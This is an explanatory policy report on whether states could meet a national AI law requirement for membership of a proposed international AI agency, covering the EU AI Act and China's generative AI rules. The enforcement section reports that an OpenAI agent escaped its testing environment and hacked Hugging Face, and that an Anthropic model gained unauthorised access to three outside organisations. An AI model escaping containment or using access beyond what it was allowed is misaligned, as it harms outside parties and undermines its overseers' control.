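# Which states could currently meet a national AI law requirement for membership of an international AI agency

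## What a national AI law requirement would ask of a state

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set standards for artificial intelligence (AI) and check whether its member states comply with them. No body with both powers exists as of December 2026, but researchers have been publishing designs for one since 2023. Several of these designs would require a state to regulate AI through national legislation before it joins, before it receives the full benefits of membership, or soon after it joins. When the legislation must come before joining, it is an accession condition, which is a requirement that a state must meet before it may join a treaty or organisation.

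How many states could meet a national AI law requirement today depends on their laws and at least as much on how the agency words the requirement. Some national AI laws require companies to assess the risks of their products and allow a regulator to fine them. Others do little more than set up a committee and support the industry. Both groups of states would qualify if the agency required only that a law exist, but hardly any might qualify if it required licences for the most powerful models.

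### Why an agency would want national law

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions that governments might create. One of them, an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", is close to the kind of AI agency this report considers. It would set international standards for advanced models, help governments implement those standards, and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper compares it with three existing bodies: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel; and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which evaluates how well countries combat money laundering. The paper leaves open how to give states a reason to take part.

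Aviation offers an example of an international body working through governments. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train local staff and help the state resolve a safety concern. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, cite that case and want a similar agency for AI, with domestic regulators overseeing the companies. One reason is secrecy. An international inspector with access to a leading AI company might take away its algorithms and training methods, and the company's home state would never agree to that. The other reason is speed. A domestic regulator can act on a violation at once, whereas the IAEA has to refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the response becomes political.

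An agency of this design depends on national officials who can demand documents, refuse permission and impose penalties, and they need a law to give them those powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also describes the risk that a state might free-ride by becoming a "compute haven", similar to a tax haven, where developers could train models without the safeguards that other states demand. A legal requirement would keep such a state from sharing in the benefits. There is precedent in the export control regimes for missile, nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which already work through their members' national laws.

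A drawback of requiring a national AI law is that fewer states would be members. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper on a new organisation that China initiated, contrasts clubs of states that already share some commitment with bodies open to any sovereign state, and suggests that many governments may find open bodies more attractive. An AI agency with this requirement would be a club in this sense, even if every state could in principle meet it.

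### Law before certification

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) whose main job would be jurisdictional certification, which means judging whether a state's regulation of AI meets a common standard. It would not certify individual companies. To be certified, a state would need to have adopted the international standards in its statutes and be able to enforce them reliably. The IAIO would probably look at results as well as legal texts, much as FATF checks countries against 11 defined outcomes.

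The content of the standards is deliberately left open so that governments can choose their own legal mechanism, but Trager and colleagues sketch one version for frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. In this version, a certified state would run separate licensing systems for models, the firms that train them and the data centres that supply the computing power.

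The model licence would apply above a set amount of training computation, for example 10^24 FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and laws use the number performed in training as a rough measure of a model's capability. Before building the system, the developer would tell the regulator what data, hardware and training procedure it planned to use. The developer or an outside party would assess the risks, and the regulator would have the technical means to check that the project ran on the declared hardware. The regulator's controls would continue after release and would include security measures against unauthorised copying of the model.

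A firm that trains large models would need its own licence, and to get it would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had complied with the rules in the past. Data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 data-centre-quality chips, would also need a licence. Their operators could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers, and would have to account for all the chips they bought and report customers who were training frontier models. Trager and colleagues want liability law to work alongside the licences, and they doubt that existing American tort and consumer protection law would be enough.

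A certificate matters because it affects trade. Participating states would ban imports of products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and would refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to those states. In the milder version, the IAIO asks governments to write such bans into their trade laws. In the stricter version, it requires the bans for certification after some lead time.

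International agreements tend to be weakly enforced, because the state that punishes a violator bears the burden while every other state benefits. The stricter version puts the punishment in each member's law, so enforcement happens by default and states would need to make a political effort to prevent it. But founding such an agreement would take more political will, and if a few large markets left, it could revert to the milder version or collapse.

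A state would therefore need to have the law in place before it could be certified, and would need certification to get market access. A state with little capacity could ask the IAIO to do the technical monitoring, but its own law would still have to provide the penalties. In 2023, Trager and colleagues presumed that the leading AI states had begun to regulate, and thought that licensing or something close to it would probably emerge in the coming years, alongside liability. Three years later, one can check this against states' current laws.

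### Law as the price of chips

Belfield also starts from a domestic regime for frontier models, which might become stricter over time. The regime would apply to training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the example figure in Trager and colleagues' plan. At first companies would only notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval before starting. Security requirements would tighten as models became more capable, and auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres. Regulators could later decide whether a company may release a high-risk model.

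An International AI Agency (IAIA), modelled on the IAEA, would harmonise these national regimes and monitor compliance with the shared standards. It would examine projects, meaning firms and computing clusters, and might one day send its own inspectors into data centres. The IAIO instead certifies whole jurisdictions, although Belfield regards the difference as one of degree.

The pressure to comply comes from a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Members of the chips agreement would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without a frontier regime certified by the IAIA. They would reconsider if the state later brought its regime up to standard. Belfield expects this to work because new chips make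 old ones obsolete within months or years, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile, and because the supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Those few governments could impose a legal requirement on everyone who wants the chips.

Here the law is a condition for benefits. A state with no AI law would break no rule, but it would not get the chips, which might feel much like exclusion to a country with big data-centre plans. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that could object, and concedes that critics may see the same unfair divide between haves and have-nots that they see in the nuclear treaty.

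A state could meet every legal requirement and still be excluded for political reasons. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes China. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips.

### Law after joining

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Their November 2025 draft would cap the computation used to train AI and require monitoring of nearly all AI chips. It measures chips in units of the H100, a data-centre chip made by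 the American company Nvidia.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training above 10^22 FLOP but below the prohibited level | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must approve on site; monitoring may follow |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
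| Holding a chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared and monitored facilities, within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Running continuously, that many chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24, which makes illegal training on unmonitored chips impractical. The 10^24 FLOP cap is also strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025.

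None of the draft's fifteen articles requires a prospective member to already have an AI law. Once a state joins, it must ban training above the caps within its jurisdiction, create or empower a domestic agency that can penalise prohibited AI research, and enact or amend whatever statutes the penalties require. Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and then passed an implementing act in 1998, and Congress amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

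*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, puts law and membership in the same order as the November draft and uses the same training caps. The two differ mainly in who would be in charge. The earlier text would create a permanent International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every party has one vote, while the November draft gives control to an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China.

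The MIRI draft also uses access to AI chips as the incentive, but its technical body would normally approve sales to parties and refuse sales to non-parties, whatever the buyer's domestic law. As far as AI legislation goes, all 193 members of the United Nations could therefore join now. They would then have to legislate quickly, because they would have 120 days to locate and register every sizeable chip cluster on their territory and would need legal powers to make the owners cooperate.

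### Six conditions drawn from the proposals

The three designs differ on when a state needs its law, but they overlap much more on what the law should eventually contain. This report derives six conditions from that overlap that an agency might set, and uses them only to compare states. No agency has adopted any of them, and none of the proposals lists them in this form.

| Condition | What it requires |
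|---|---|
| Statute condition | The state has an AI act in force, whatever the act contains. |
| Duties condition | AI-specific legal duties bind companies throughout the country, whether an act or a ministry's rules impose them. |
| Supervision condition | A named authority can investigate breaches of those duties and penalise them. |
| Frontier-model condition | The law places specific duties on developers of the most capable models, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. |
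| Permission condition | The law requires state approval or filing before companies train or release certain models. |
| Trade condition | The law restricts trade in AI chips or AI products with states outside the agency. |

The statute condition is the weakest possible reading of Trager and colleagues' demand that states adopt standards by statute. It requires only that a law exist, whatever the law does. Negotiators might still settle on it because it is so easy to verify. An AI act here means a law whose main subject is AI, passed by a national legislature or by the legislature of the European Union (EU). A data protection law with a clause on automated decisions is not an AI act.

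Binding rules from a ministry count toward the duties condition. Trager and colleagues leave the legal mechanism to each government, and Belfield counts China's regulation on generative AI as frontier regulation although it is not an act of the legislature. The duties must be specific to AI, so a general law on product safety or fraud does not qualify, even if courts regularly apply it to AI companies.

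The supervision condition has two models: the enforcement capacity that the IAIO would assess, and the domestic agency that the MIRI draft obliges each party to empower. The condition covers only legal powers, so some states will look better on it than they deserve. Judging whether an authority has the staff and skill to use its powers would take an evaluation of the FATF type, and no agency yet exists to carry one out.

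All three proposals focus mainly on a small number of very capable models, which a general AI law may not mention. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) separates duties specific to general-purpose models from rules that cover AI in general. The frontier-model condition depends on a similar distinction. A state that regulates hiring software and the labelling of synthetic video has imposed AI-specific duties, but not on the developers that an agency's designers are worried about.

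The frontier-model condition doesn't set a FLOP threshold. The proposals' thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^26, and any fixed number would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold, the full range of the proposed thresholds, in a little over four years. A law can identify the most capable models by computation, by tested capability or by official designation.

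The permission condition reflects the licences in Trager and colleagues' plan, the pre-approval in Belfield's and the on-site inspectors in MIRI's. It is more lenient than any of them because a state can meet it by requiring either a filing or an approval. With a filing, the state at least learns about a model before the public can use it. The requirement need not cover frontier models, so a state could meet this condition by requiring a filing for ordinary chatbots and still fail the frontier-model condition.

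No proposal requires a state to have banned large training runs before it applies for membership. The MIRI draft would ban them, but as an obligation on states that have joined. Such a ban would make little sense as a condition of accession, since a state that stopped alone would give up its AI industry with no assurance that its rivals would do the same.

No state can meet the trade condition in full today. It requires a state to treat countries inside the agency differently from those outside it, which is impossible until an agency exists and has members or certified states. Until then, a state could at most legislate to follow the agency's list once there is one. Several governments already restrict trade in AI chips. Ho and colleagues mention American, Japanese and Dutch controls on sales of certain chips and chip-making equipment to China. These controls show that such restrictions are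 legally possible, but the governments choose the targets for their own security reasons, not because of the buyer's AI law. A fair assessment would therefore record no state as passing in full and note separately which states have controls they could adapt.

An agency could not sensibly require its first members to meet the trade condition either, since there would be no outsiders to restrict until a state had joined. Trager and colleagues' stricter version deals with this by including a lead time, so that states would first be certified on the basis of their domestic regulation and add the trade restrictions later.

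### Rules for the count

The count covers the 193 member states of the United Nations. This excludes Taiwan, which has an AI act and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so its result is listed separately from the total. An agency would face the same problem with Taiwan's status. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

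Only law in force in early December 2026 counts. Bills, strategies, voluntary codes, and acts that have been adopted but are not yet in force do not count. If an act takes effect in stages, only the stages that have begun count. The date can change the result considerably. In September 2024, for example, Belfield could list the United States among the places with frontier regulation, partly because of an executive order that President Trump revoked four months later.

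This report judges each of the six conditions separately, because a state may pass a demanding condition while failing one that looks easier. For example, a country with strict ministerial rules but no AI act meets the duties condition and fails the statute condition. The opposite is true of a country whose AI act only creates an advisory council. A single score would hide these differences, so there is no overall pass mark.

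Laws made below the national level do not count for the whole country, because companies elsewhere in the country do not have to follow them. Laws made above the national level count if they bind companies directly, so a single EU AI act can count for all 27 member states.

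## The European Union's AI Act and its 27 member states

The European Union's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a single law covering all 27 member states and entered into force on 1 August 2024. National parliaments must turn an EU directive into national law, but a regulation applies directly once the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have adopted it. Companies in all member states must then comply, and national courts must apply the regulation even where a national statute conflicts with it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, ends with the usual statement that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Developers from outside the EU, including American and Chinese companies, must also comply with the Act if they put a model or product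 on the EU market.

All 27 states therefore meet the statute condition, including those whose own parliaments have never passed a law on AI.

Each member state must still appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates AI products and can order changes to them, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test certain products before sale. It must also set penalties for companies that break the rules and, by 2 August 2027, have a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out new systems under official supervision. Companies' duties start on the dates in the Act whether or not the state has done this.

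### What applies now and what the EU has postponed

The Act's duties start in stages. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk stage by 16 months for some systems and 12 months for others.

| Date | What starts to apply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI | In force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | In force, with a transition for older models |
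| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose model duties | In force |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | In force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and education | Postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 |

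The original bans cover practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour. The two that began on 2 December concern AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these new bans if it designed the system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions against it.

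The transparency duties affect many more companies. Chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and companies must label deepfakes, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T.

The high-risk duties make up the largest part of the Act. They will require companies to manage risks, check the quality of their data and ensure that a human can intervene. According to the amending regulation, the EU postponed these duties partly because technical standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set up their authorities. A system already on the market before the new dates will be exempt until its design changes significantly. If even one unit of a model is sold before those dates, later units of the same model are also exempt. For systems that public authorities use, the exemption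 ends in August 2030.

All 27 member states meet the duties condition through the AI Act's bans, transparency rules and general-purpose model rules. If the condition required high-risk duties, no member state could meet it before December 2027.

### Duties for the most capable models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is ten times the example figure in Trager and colleagues' plan and a tenth of Belfield's. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold,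 and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose such risks.

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

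Models on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, according to *The AI Act*, a guide by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Since developers replace their leading models every few months, few of the most capable models still benefit from this delay. All 27 states meet the frontier-model condition, which requires this kind of duty.

It is less clear whether the Act meets the permission condition. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the 10^25 threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will. Developers plan training on that scale in advance and know roughly how much computation they have set aside, so the notice should normally arrive before the public can use the model. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model, and the Commission issues no licence.

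That filing is minimal, but a filing is enough, so the 27 member states pass. They would fail if the agency required licences or prior approval. The postponed high-risk rules will change little here. They will require outside tests before sale for some products, including certain biometric systems, but those tests cover particular uses, not the training or release of frontier models.

### The Commission's first use of its powers

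The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began. Its main powers are to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), put the evaluation unit's staff at 36.

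The Commission used the powers within weeks. In late August it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to AFP reporting in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

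Two incidents in the summer had made the question urgent. An AI agent from the American developer OpenAI escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A model from Anthropic, also American, gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the requests as the first test of the Act's limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Euronews report said that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

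The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December it was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not yet fined either company.

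The Act may not cover these incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. The Commission's best answer is probably that the systemic-risk duties cover risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

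The outcome would matter to an AI agency that wanted regulators involved before or during training. If the exemption covers the incidents, a company could develop a dangerous model inside the EU and might avoid the strictest duties while it kept the model off the market. The 27 member states would still meet the frontier-model condition because the duties exist, but an agency that looked at results as well as legal texts might not certify them.

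Some also doubt the EU's capacity to enforce the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times estimate that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was not at the level he would like. In November several civil society groups and researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. These doubts do not affect the result on the supervision condition, which covers only legal powers.

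### States without a national authority

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, the products that people use. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint those authorities. Most missed the deadline, and the Commission may open infringement procedures against states that do so.

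According to the Future of Life Institute's state-by-state overview, only nine states had appointed both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

| Position on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority appointed (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One authority appointed, or only a draft law or announcement (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
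| None appointed (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Some of these entries have probably changed since. Poland's bill had passed the lower house six days earlier and was awaiting a decision by the upper house. *Single Point of Contact*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a contact point for the other member states, which suggests that Germany has made progress.

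*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped the authorities again on 1 September and found that only Bulgaria's arrangements remained undefined. That is a much better result than in June, but part of the difference may come from the method, because the September map includes Austria's AI service desk and Belgium's telecoms regulator, neither of which had been formally appointed as of June.

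Denmark's position is worse than it appears in the table. A law in force since August 2025 names three Danish authorities, but a year later the responsible ministry told reporters it was still working out who would supervise the new transparency rules. The government had introduced a bill to settle this, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026. The chair of the country's Data Ethics Council told B.T. that a citizen who discovers an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

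A state in this position passes the supervision condition for the duties that most concern an AI agency. The AI Office can investigate a general-purpose model and fine its developer on behalf of the whole Union, and those powers don't depend on whether Bulgaria has appointed anyone.

The July amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can enter business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties until a company complies. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities have to assist the Office, and some national laws require a judge's permission first.

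Member states, rather than the AI Office, enforce the Act against companies that build products on another company's model and against most companies that only use AI. For example, Estonia would be responsible if an Estonian start-up built a chatbot on an American model and failed to tell users that it is a machine. If Estonia has not both appointed an authority and set penalties, the duty to tell users still applies, but nobody can enforce it under the Act.

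All 27 states meet the supervision condition if a Union authority can satisfy it for general-purpose models, which is the reasonable reading for an agency concerned with frontier AI. If the agency required an authority for every AI-specific duty, between eight states (the June list without Denmark) and 26 (the September map without Bulgaria) would meet it.

### Whether the Union or its members would join

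The proposals for an AI agency refer to states, and the European Union is not a state. Under the EU treaties, though, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The AI Act is a set of common rules, so France or Poland could hardly accept international standards for frontier models on its own. The Union is also responsible for trade policy, which would matter for a chip agreement like Belfield's, even though the Netherlands has its own controls on chip-making equipment. National governments keep control of military and national security uses of AI, which the Act excludes.

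If the agency dealt with both areas, the Union and its members would most likely both join, as they have done in the World Trade Organization. The IAEA, by contrast, admits only states. The Union can sign an AI treaty in its own name, as it did with the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2024.

Current diplomacy suggests that states would join the agency individually, perhaps alongside the EU. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it individually, and the EU has backed it, according to Uuk.

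| Who joins | Members of the agency | UN member states among them |
|---|---|---|
| The member states only | 27 | 27 |
| The Union and the member states | 28 | 27 |
| The Union only | 1 | 0 |

The last row looks odd because companies in all 27 countries would still have to follow the agency's standards through EU law. In every case, 27 states meet the legal requirement, and only the number of seats and perhaps votes changes. Other governments would be unlikely to let the EU cast 28 votes, and treaties that admit the Union usually let either the Union or its members vote on a given matter, but not both.

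Because the 27 member states share one law, they would also meet or fail most conditions together. If the agency found the systemic-risk duties too weak, it would have to refuse all 27, and no government could fix the problem alone. The Commission would need to propose an amendment, and the Parliament and the Council would need to agree to it. This process can be quick. The Digital Omnibus took under eight months from proposal to adoption, although much of it loosened the rules.

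Italy comes closest to a second, independent claim to membership. Its Law No. 132/2025, which entered into force on 10 October 2025, was the first national law in the Union to implement the AI Act. It makes the National Cybersecurity Agency the market surveillance authority and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026) records that a legislative decree on the national authorities followed in October 2026. The law also contains rules of its own. For example, it makes spreading harmful deepfakes a crime and requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI.

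Italy's law does not affect whether it meets the six conditions, because it already meets them through the EU. The law would matter only if the agency required an act of the state's own parliament. Denmark, Finland and Slovenia could then also cite national AI laws, although these mainly appoint authorities. Ireland and Hungary appointed theirs by government order, which would not be enough. A clause requiring "national legislation" without mentioning the EU could therefore cut the number of qualifying states from 27 to about four, even though companies in the other 23 would still have the same duties. EU negotiators would presumably catch this drafting mistake.

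### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are outside the EU but take part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) and adopt much of its legislation. The EU has marked the AI Act as relevant to the EEA, but this does not make it binding there. The three countries and the EU first have to agree to add it to the EEA Agreement, and Norway and Iceland then have to make it part of their national law.

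In June 2026 Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein were still examining the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute, and attended the meetings of the EU's AI Board as observers. A Norwegian or Icelandic company must comply with the Act if it sells an AI product in Germany, but not if it sells only at home. On that evidence, none of the three states meets the conditions through EU law.

Norway has prepared the most. It has chosen its communications authority to coordinate supervision, and in June it expected its law implementing the AI Act to come into force during the summer. If that law is now in force, Norway would meet the statute condition and probably the duties condition, and the number of European states that pass would rise from 27 to 28. Norway and Finland lead the initiative for an international AI safety body. If Norway's law is not yet in force, only Finland of the two could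 currently meet a national AI law requirement.

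## China's binding AI rules in the absence of a general AI act

China has no AI act, but its ministries have regulated AI since 2022. Their rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, almost a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess the model's security and file it with the government, and officials can keep the chatbot offline until they are satisfied. China could therefore meet a membership requirement for binding duties but fail one for an act of parliament.

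### Where the AI rules rank in Chinese law

Chinese national law has three main levels below the constitution. The National People's Congress (NPC), which is the legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations. Ministries issue rules, often jointly, which must stay within the laws and regulations above them. Ministries also issue notices called normative documents, which rank below the rules.

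A law can create fines of any size, but lower-level State Council regulations and ministry rules can create them only within limits, according to Mondaq's *A plausible administrative effort to constrain the discretionary power*.

China's AI-specific rules for companies come from the ministries. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) describe a system of ministry rules and normative documents based on three broader laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

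| Instrument | Level | In force since | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Law | January 2026 | No new duties for companies |
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | Ministry rule | March 2022 | Services that recommend, rank or filter content |
| Deep synthesis provisions | Ministry rule | January 2023 | Services that generate text, voices, images or virtual people, and their technical suppliers |
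| Interim measures on generative AI | Ministry rule | August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public |
| Labelling measures | Normative document | September 2025 | Generative AI services, online platforms, app stores and users |
| Ethics review measures (trial) | Normative document | April 2026 | Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks |
| Human-like interaction measures | Ministry rule | July 2026 | AI companions and similar services, and app stores |

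China's only binding AI rule at the level of a law contains little regulation. In October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law and added its first article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendments did not change network operators' duties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.

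They did raise the fines for neglecting those duties. The maximum is now RMB 10 million (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure and RMB 2 million for other network operators. The increase affects AI companies because the generative AI measures use the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other laws.

### What companies must do

The core of China's system of binding AI rules is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other central bodies. The measures apply to anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through a programming interface.

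Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, work to prevent discrimination and protect what users type in. Their output must uphold "Core Socialist Values". If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

The measures create no fines of their own. Where the broader laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked.

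The labelling measures require AI-generated content to carry a visible or audible mark for people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check uploads for the hidden mark and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. Users who post such content must declare it. The measures refer to other laws and rules for penalties. China's labelling duties began eleven months before the EU's transparency duties.

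The newest rules cover AI companions, which imitate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, and must get a guardian's consent before letting children under 14 use other companion services. Providers must also intervene when a user seems suicidal, and remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

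These measures set fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and up to RMB 200,000 (about $30,000) if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million. Limits on the fines that ministry rules can set probably explain much of the difference. However, an order to stop the service would cost a large Chinese company far more than the fine.

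China meets the duties condition because all of these duties are specific to AI and apply throughout the mainland. Hong Kong and Macau have separate legal systems, and the ministries' rules do not apply there. An agency would need a clause on the two territories, if only to stop developers from moving data centres to Hong Kong to avoid the agency's standards.

### How a chatbot gets onto the public register

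A generative AI service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice this includes nearly every public chatbot and image generator. The measures say little about the procedure. The fullest account comes from Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who reviewed official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers warned that the process was poorly formalised and kept changing, but its main steps were these:

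1. The company files its algorithm under the 2022 provisions, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests its model and writes a security self-assessment.
3. It submits the assessment for a separate generative AI filing, together with its user agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. It gives the provincial branch of the CAC test accounts, so that officials or outside testers can try the model before the public does.
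5. If the officials are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. Once they accept it, the service goes on a public list.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the double filing still existed in 2026. Companies can now use a national standard for the self-assessment, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. Its American translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. A product that merely calls a model already on the list needs only a local registration.

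Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang points to lawyers' observations that many companies merely register their assessments with the local CAC office. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on the main point, that officials get access before release and can stop a launch. No company formally fails, but some may have to repeat the process for a long time.

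China's legal hierarchy may explain the use of the word "filing". Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry rule cannot create a licence, so the CAC could not have openly set up a licensing system in 2023 without the State Council or the legislature.

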